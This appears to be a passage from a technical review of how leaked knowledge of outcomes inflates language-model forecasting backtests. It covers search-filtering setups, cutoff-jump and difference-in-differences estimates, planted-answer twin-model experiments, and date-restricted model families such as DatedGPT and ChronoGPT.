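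The forecasting agents can make up to 100 searches and page reads per question. Half of the results for each search come from an archive of about 20 million English news pages saved before 1 July, plus 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before that date. The search software ranks this half using only statistics from the archive, so the same search always returns the same archive results. The archive has few pages from companies and regulators, so the other half comes from a live web search limited to earlier dates.

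Before an agent sees a live page, the software fetches it, strips out menus and advertisements, and passes it to a reviewing model that isn't given the question or the answer. The reviewer assesses whether the text could have been public before 1 July. The software withholds the page if it contains later information or if the reviewer can't tell. The software also blocks 14 prediction-market sites and hides the search engine's titles and summaries, which may reflect later events. The reviewing cost about $1,200 in total.

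In the tests that used only live search, the reviewer withheld 16% of about 302,600 pages. Wang and colleagues reviewed 3,087 pages a second time with the same model set to reason for longer. The two reviews agreed on 95.7%, and the first had let through only 14 pages (0.5%) that the second judged to contain later information. But searches by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash returned about 250 pages per question, so at that rate roughly one leaking page per question would get through, though it might have nothing to do with the answer. The second review would also miss any mistake that the model makes at both settings. It is more reassuring that agents with only live search scored at most 1.5 points higher, on a scale of 100, than agents with only the archive, which can't leak.

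The questions are less well protected than the search. The agents could search the open web when they wrote the first round of questions, which supplied at most 77 of the final 254, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions came from writers who could see the outcomes. A separate agent checked that each AI-written question was still open on 1 July. For the Polymarket questions, the stated rule is that the market closed after that date, which would let in a market like the one on the ferry strike. Wang and colleagues saved the price just before 1 July, which would help to identify such markets.

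The set also includes questions with deadlines up to 184 days after 1 July, but every outcome was settled by 17 September, 78 days after 1 July. A question with a deadline after 17 September could therefore be included only if it resolved early. One example question is whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September, and another question in the set is whether Kimi K3 would be released by the end of July. The models tested include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K3, so a model that can identify itself by name has a strong hint about the answer.

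Wang and colleagues chose 1 July because it follows every cutoff they list. They argue that none of the models seems to know the outcomes, because the models scored poorly without search. Only Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest of the eight models that could search, would meet the stricter rule that the as-of date must follow the model's release. Wang and colleagues designed the software to generate questions for any later date, so they can repeat the test under that rule. For models released in September, they would have to wait for events from October onwards to resolve, so the first results would arrive about as late as those of a live test.

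## Measuring how much leaked knowledge raises a score

A backtest sometimes has to include questions from before a model's release because too few newer ones have resolved. To check how much of the score comes from leaked answers, evaluators usually compare the model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. They suspect leakage if the model did better on the earlier questions.

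### The before-and-after check

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran this check on five leading models that should have passed it. For each model, they used only ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. If the stated cutoffs are right, no answer could have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how much better the model's Brier score was than the crowd's in each half.

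Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to what they call recency. A model legitimately has more information about the months just after its cutoff, because its training data describes the situation leading up to them, and this information becomes outdated.

The gap depended on how long a period the questions covered. The one model that passed, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models on the same questions, from 2 March 2026 onwards, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

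A drop in score after the cutoff doesn't show that a model memorized anything. Stale knowledge could cause the drop, and so could changes in the questions over time. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) makes the second point about simulated trading, where market conditions differ before and after the cutoff.

Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can also fail to reveal that it saw the material. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models over 26 months with questions that a language model had written from research papers, and found no drop in scores after the cutoff. When the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, scores did drop. Having a language model rephrase the questions in a coding benchmark also removed its known drop. Many forecasting benchmarks now use AI-written questions, so the lack of a drop on them is only weak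 evidence that a model didn't see the material.

### Why more questions don't help

A model that averages 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff, where lower is better, may be a good forecaster with no leaked knowledge, or a mediocre one that remembered some of the answers and would otherwise have scored 0.20. Both explanations fit the same forecasts and outcomes. Scores from after the cutoff can't show which is right, because the model's performance without leaked knowledge may differ between the two periods by any amount.

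Zhang and Stadie prove this, assuming only that leakage doesn't worsen scores and that it stops at the cutoff. Under those assumptions, the score in this example without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1, the worst possible. More questions would make the 0.10 more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

The upper end is unrealistic, since a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Even if an evaluator assumes that the model would have scored at least that well without leakage, leakage could have improved the score by anywhere from 0 to 0.15. Narrowing the range further requires information from outside the backtest.

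### What a partial memory is worth

A model can benefit from a leaked answer that it only partly remembers. Zhang and Stadie describe partial memory as moving the honest forecast, the one the model would make without the leak, some fraction of the way towards the outcome. For example, if the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happened, partial memory moves the forecast from 0.3 towards 1.

| Distance moved towards the answer | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
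|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.4900 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 19% |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| All the way | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

If leaked knowledge moves a forecast halfway to the outcome, the Brier score improves by three-quarters as much as if the forecast had moved all the way. The Brier score squares the error, so halving the error divides the score by four. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome lowers the score by w(2 − w) times what it would have been without the leak.

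The formula also shows that leakage improves a score substantially only if the honest forecast was far from the outcome and the model learned the outcome in training, which is more likely when many publications reported it. An upset in a national election meets both conditions. If everybody expected the result, an honest forecast of 0.95 already scores 0.0025, so leakage can barely improve it. A surprise in a village council election may not appear in the training data at all. Five half-remembered upsets among 100 questions would improve the average score by 0.018, while five half-remembered expected results would improve it by 0.0001. The share of questions that a model has seen is therefore a poor measure of how much leakage has improved its score.

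The formula assumes that memory always moves a forecast towards the recorded outcome. This can be false for disputed questions like the one on the ferry strike, where a correct memory may contradict the ruling. The methods below don't need this assumption, but they measure only the net effect of helpful and misleading memories.

### The jump at the cutoff

The training cutoff can serve as the outside information. A model's accuracy without leaked knowledge should change gradually from week to week, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A sudden worsening at that date is therefore a sign of leakage. If a model's average score worsens from 0.10 on questions that resolved just before the cutoff to 0.18 on those that resolved just after, the jump is 0.08. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity.

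The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To correct a whole backtest, the evaluator would have to take the trend in scores after the cutoff, where there is no leakage, and extend it back over the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, and the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102 depending on the curve they fitted. They therefore report jumps but not corrected scores.

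The method also fails if the cutoff is in the wrong place. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models from seven developers by asking what happened to an economic outcome in a given month, 20 times for each month. The models' recall collapsed up to eight months before the developer's stated cutoff. If a model's knowledge effectively ends five months before its stated cutoff, an evaluator who compares the 90 days on either side of the stated date is comparing two sets of questions without leaked answers, and will find no jump even if the model knows most of the older answers.

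### A clean model for comparison

An evaluator can also compare the suspect model with one that can't know any of the answers, usually an older model whose cutoff falls before the first question. Suppose the suspect model's average score worsens from 0.10 on questions before its cutoff to 0.18 on questions after it, while the older model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. Leakage can't explain the older model's change of 0.03, so the evaluator subtracts it from the suspect model's change of 0.08 and attributes the remaining 0.05 to leakage. The suspect model's pre-cutoff score is then corrected from 0.10 to 0.15. This method, called difference-in-differences, covers the whole backtest, unlike the jump.

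Without leakage, the two models' scores would have to change by the same amount between the periods, though the models don't have to be equally good. This is hard to arrange because a model old enough to be clean may also be too weak or out of date to respond to events the way a newer one does. If the clean model scored 0.24 in both periods, the evaluator would attribute the whole 0.08 to leakage. The opposite mismatch can hide leakage. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the two models' trends over a period when both are clean, repeating the estimate at dates where it should find no effect, and trying more than one clean model.

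*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 resolved Metaculus questions and found that telling a model to ignore everything after the as-of date didn't reproduce real ignorance. Jia cites the result as a 52% gap in performance between pretended and true ignorance. Although it would be easier to get the clean answers by giving the suspect model this instruction, they would probably still reflect leaked knowledge.

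### Rewording the question

An evaluator with neither a reliable cutoff nor a clean model can ask each question in several wordings and average the answers, so that the result doesn't depend on any one phrasing. They can then check the errors for a pattern that partial memory would leave.

Suppose a model would forecast 50% on every question without leaked knowledge, and its memory of the outcomes moves each forecast halfway to the answer. The model then gives 75% to events that happened and 25% to events that didn't. If it were well calibrated, about a quarter of the events it gave 75% would not have happened, but all of them did. Its forecasts are all too close to 50%.

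This test can detect leakage but can't measure it. The signal is equally strong whether memory moves the forecasts a quarter or three-quarters of the way to the true outcomes, although the first gives 44% of the score gain from perfect recall and the second gives 94%. The signal disappears if a model remembers every answer perfectly, because it then makes no errors.

Language models also tend to be overconfident, which produces the opposite pattern and can hide the signal. The evaluator has to correct for this first, using questions that the model can't have seen. When Zhang and Stadie tried the test on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the result was significant with one standard correction method but not with another. They had decided beforehand to treat such a disagreement as a failure.

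### Planting the answers

Zhang and Stadie first checked their methods by reanalysing Hubble, a set of models whose developers had inserted benchmark questions and answers into the training data a known number of times. One copy of an item raised accuracy by about one percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

Hubble's questions have no dates, so Zhang and Stadie also trained twin copies of one Qwen3.5 model. They trained both on the same 95 million tokens of text, mixed with news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. The first twin's articles included the outcomes, and the second twin got the same articles with the outcomes removed.

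Zhang and Stadie randomly varied the number of articles per question. With no articles, the twins scored the same. One article improved the Brier score of the twin that saw outcomes by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 articles by 0.063.

With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.010 on the fifth of questions that the uninformed twin had forecast best and 0.128 on the fifth it had forecast worst. This fits the idea that leakage concentrates on surprises, although the formula overstated the gain on the hardest questions. The pattern is much less useful for finding suspect questions in advance. When Zhang and Stadie grouped the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the improvement was 0.053 for the most uncertain group and 0.068 for each of the other two.

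The jump method located the planted leak correctly. The estimated jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 in the twin exposed to outcomes and 0.012 in the other twin. At a date 120 days earlier, where there should have been no jump, the estimate was −0.014.

But the true improvement on the planted questions averaged only 0.024, less than half the jump. Of the planted outcomes, 83% were No, and the twin that saw them shifted its forecasts towards No on all questions. This did little harm on the earlier questions, where No was usually right, but worsened its score on the later ones, where 36% of the answers were Yes. The jump included this worsening as well as the gain from memory, so subtracting the whole jump from the earlier score would overcorrect.

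### Results on released models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in four released models at each model's cutoff, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. The last column gives the smallest jump the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Model | Cutoff | Estimated jump | Smallest reliably detectable jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
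| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

None of the jumps is statistically significant, but the tests could have missed sizable ones. The planted leak, for example, improved scores by 0.024 on average, less than half the smallest figure in the last column.

A separate test used GPT-5 as the clean model for five others, with July 2025 as the dividing date. The raw before-and-after gap was positive for all five, between 0.006 and 0.060. After Zhang and Stadie subtracted GPT-5's own change, the estimates ran from −0.034 to +0.020, and none was significantly positive. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, which illustrates how a weak comparison model can inflate the estimate. The smallest effects these tests could reliably detect were between 0.046 and 0.098. The dividing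 date also probably fell inside Qwen3.5's training period, so the test would have missed leakage of equal size on both sides.

GPT-5.5 was the exception when Zhang and Stadie used a cleaner comparison. They compared its later answers with ForecastBench's archived forecasts from two older OpenAI models on the same questions. Those forecasts predate the outcomes, so they can't contain leaked answers. The jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff was 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), about five times the yearly improvement of the best models on ForecastBench.

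This is good evidence that some outcomes from before the cutoff reached GPT-5.5, but the size of the effect on its score is uncertain. Only 60 of the 399 questions came from before the cutoff, and the same kind of test produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no model had a cutoff. The estimate may also include side effects like the lean towards No. The earlier test of GPT-5.5 probably found a smaller effect because its two comparison models had cutoffs in January 2026, so the same answers could have reached them too.

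The method also found contamination that earlier researchers had documented in LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. The success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had jumps of 9 and 9.5 percentage points at the models' respective cutoffs. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested.

### Disputed and misdated questions

The jump is sharp only if each question is dated by when its answer became available. Zhang and Stadie sort questions by resolution date, which can be days or weeks later for a disputed question. With a cutoff of 30 June, for example, the ferry strike market would count as clean, even though the newspaper had already reported the agreement.

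Suppose there are 100 questions on each side of the cutoff, and the model scores 0.10 on questions whose answers it has seen and 0.18 on the rest. The true jump is 0.08. If the model had already seen the answers to 20 of the supposedly clean questions, its average score on that group would be 0.164 and the jump would shrink to 0.064. Zhang and Stadie point out a similar problem with outcomes that are nearly certain before they are official, such as an election with decisive polls. Knowing the polls is legitimate, but it also improves the scores after the cutoff and makes the jump smaller.

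Delays in collecting training data also affect the average score on questions from before the cutoff, because news from the last weeks before it may not have reached the developer in time. If the training data lacks the answers to 25 of the 100 earlier questions, that group averages 0.12 instead of 0.10. Both problems together reduce the measured jump to 0.044, little more than half its true size.

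When some questions have misleading dates, the evaluator can rerun the estimate using the date each answer became public. Moving the cutoff earlier and later, as Zhang and Stadie did for GPT-5.5, doesn't fix the problem because it shifts every question by the same amount.

1. Sort the questions near the cutoff by the date of public knowledge instead of the resolution date, and leave out any that could fall on either side.
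2. Leave out questions with disputed outcomes, as Tao and colleagues do in their benchmark.
3. Estimate the jump again and publish it beside the original.

In the example, this moves the 20 misdated questions to the earlier group and restores the jump to 0.08. Accounting for the collection delay requires a separate run that leaves out the last month or two before the cutoff. This works only if the model's honest accuracy changes little over the gap.

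Most of the questions that move to the earlier group will have resolved Yes, because a No often isn't certain until the deadline. A model that tends to forecast high would then seem to do better before the cutoff. The evaluator should score a clean model on the same re-sorted questions and subtract its jump from the tested model's.

### Models with fixed cutoffs

Some researchers avoid unreliable cutoffs by training small models only on text from before a fixed date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, built twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They dated each web page by when a crawler saved it, so no page could contain text written after its date. To teach the models to follow instructions, they made questions and answers from each year's pages, using only words from the source page and a list of connecting words.

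These models have 1.3 billion parameters each, far fewer than the leading systems, but comparing them can show how much later knowledge helps. Yan and colleagues had them judge whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, then compared models trained only up to the year before each headline with the 2024 model, which could have read about what happened next. Each standard deviation of extra information in the 2024 model's judgments corresponded to 0.264 percentage points of next-day return, a highly significant amount.

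Other model families cover longer periods. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents the accuracy of its ChronoGPT models as a conservative lower bound on what a forecaster can achieve without leakage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained on historical text. Events after a model's cutoff should be more surprising to it, and they are, although in some cases surprise starts to rise shortly before the cutoff.

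These models are far too weak to serve as the clean model for GPT-5.5. They are mainly useful for showing what a model can achieve on a given set of questions when it can't know the answers.

### What models remember about the economy

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used ChronoGPT this way to study forecasts based on the US Federal Reserve's statements and minutes from 2000 to 2026. ChronoGPT has a version with training data ending on 31 December of each year from 1999 to 2024. The study gave each document to the version whose data ended the year before, so the outcome could not be in that version's training data. It compared these versions with seven open models released in 2024, whose training data could have included most of the outcomes.

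In one probe, Arunkumar and colleagues gave models a quarter, such as the third quarter of 2014, but no document, and asked whether the first official estimate of economic growth was above 2%. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to a quarter with growth above 2% than to one below it. Random guessing gives 0.50.

| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, using the version from the year before | 0.48 |
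| ChronoGPT version ending in 2011 | 0.64 |
| Seven open models from 2024 | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The 2011 version could not have learned most of the answers in training, yet it scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards. A model can score this well if its biases happen to match the facts, for example if it tends to answer "above" for dates in a period when growth was usually strong. An evaluator who used 0.50 as the baseline would mistake the effect of such biases for memorized answers.

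Six of the seven open models still did significantly better than the year-before versions. They seemed to remember which years had strong growth, but the data were too limited to show whether they remembered individual quarters. Their advantage over ChronoGPT's 2024 version, which could also have seen the outcomes, was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The study therefore doesn't show whether larger models remember more than a small one that has also had the chance to see the outcomes.

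A second probe tested whether models knew if the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. Versions of DatedGPT whose training data ended the year before scored 0.79, even though they couldn't have known the answer. Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain the score and drew no conclusion from the probe.

They also tried to tell whether a document had been in a model's training data from how familiar the model was with it. The results mostly reflected the document's age and type, since the Federal Reserve's language has changed over the years. For one open model, OLMo-2, they could search the training text directly. The last Federal Reserve document they found was from 2 November 2022, about a year before the cutoff on the developer's information page. This agrees with Jia's finding that a model's knowledge can end well before its stated cutoff.

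Finally, Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether memory improved forecasts. They fed each model's reading of the latest document into a statistical model that estimates growth in the current quarter. Compared with the year-before versions, the models that could have known outcomes ranged from 0.9% worse to 3.4% better. With only 50 quarters of data, the smallest improvement the test could reliably detect ranged from 8.8% to 13.1%. Leaving out 2021 made the estimated improvement negative for every model. The statistical model predicted growth no better than a running average of past figures, so it was poorly suited to detecting a small effect.

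### Comparing the two studies

Both studies use forecasters that can't know the answers as the baseline, instead of the model's own later score or random guessing. Zhang and Stadie conclude that backtests are worth keeping if the evaluator has one defensible reference, and would adjust the score where the assumptions hold. But Arunkumar and colleagues advise against relying on forecast accuracy at all. They would instead ask models directly about past outcomes and compare the answers with those of memory-free models.

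Much of the disagreement comes from the data. Zhang and Stadie had 1,646 questions on many subjects, while the study of growth had 50 quarters of one economy, and two pandemic years dominated the errors. But Zhang and Stadie's figures partly support the other side, because they would need roughly seven times as many questions to reliably detect an effect of 0.02 instead of 0.053 in the GPT-5.5 row of the table.

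Direct probes are easier to run and more sensitive, but they don't give a number to subtract from the score. A model may recall that growth was strong in 2021 without using that fact when it forecasts from a document. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* notes that a probe tests only one way of drawing the information out, so a model may still have leaked knowledge when a probe finds none.

An evaluator can use a probe to check whether a model remembers events from the period, use the cutoff jump to estimate whether this affects its scores, and publish the smallest effect the test could have detected. These steps can detect a leak as large as the one in GPT-5.5, but they can't reliably rank leading systems that are 0.003 apart. Zhang and Stadie themselves recommend using questions about the future whenever the evaluator can wait for the answers.
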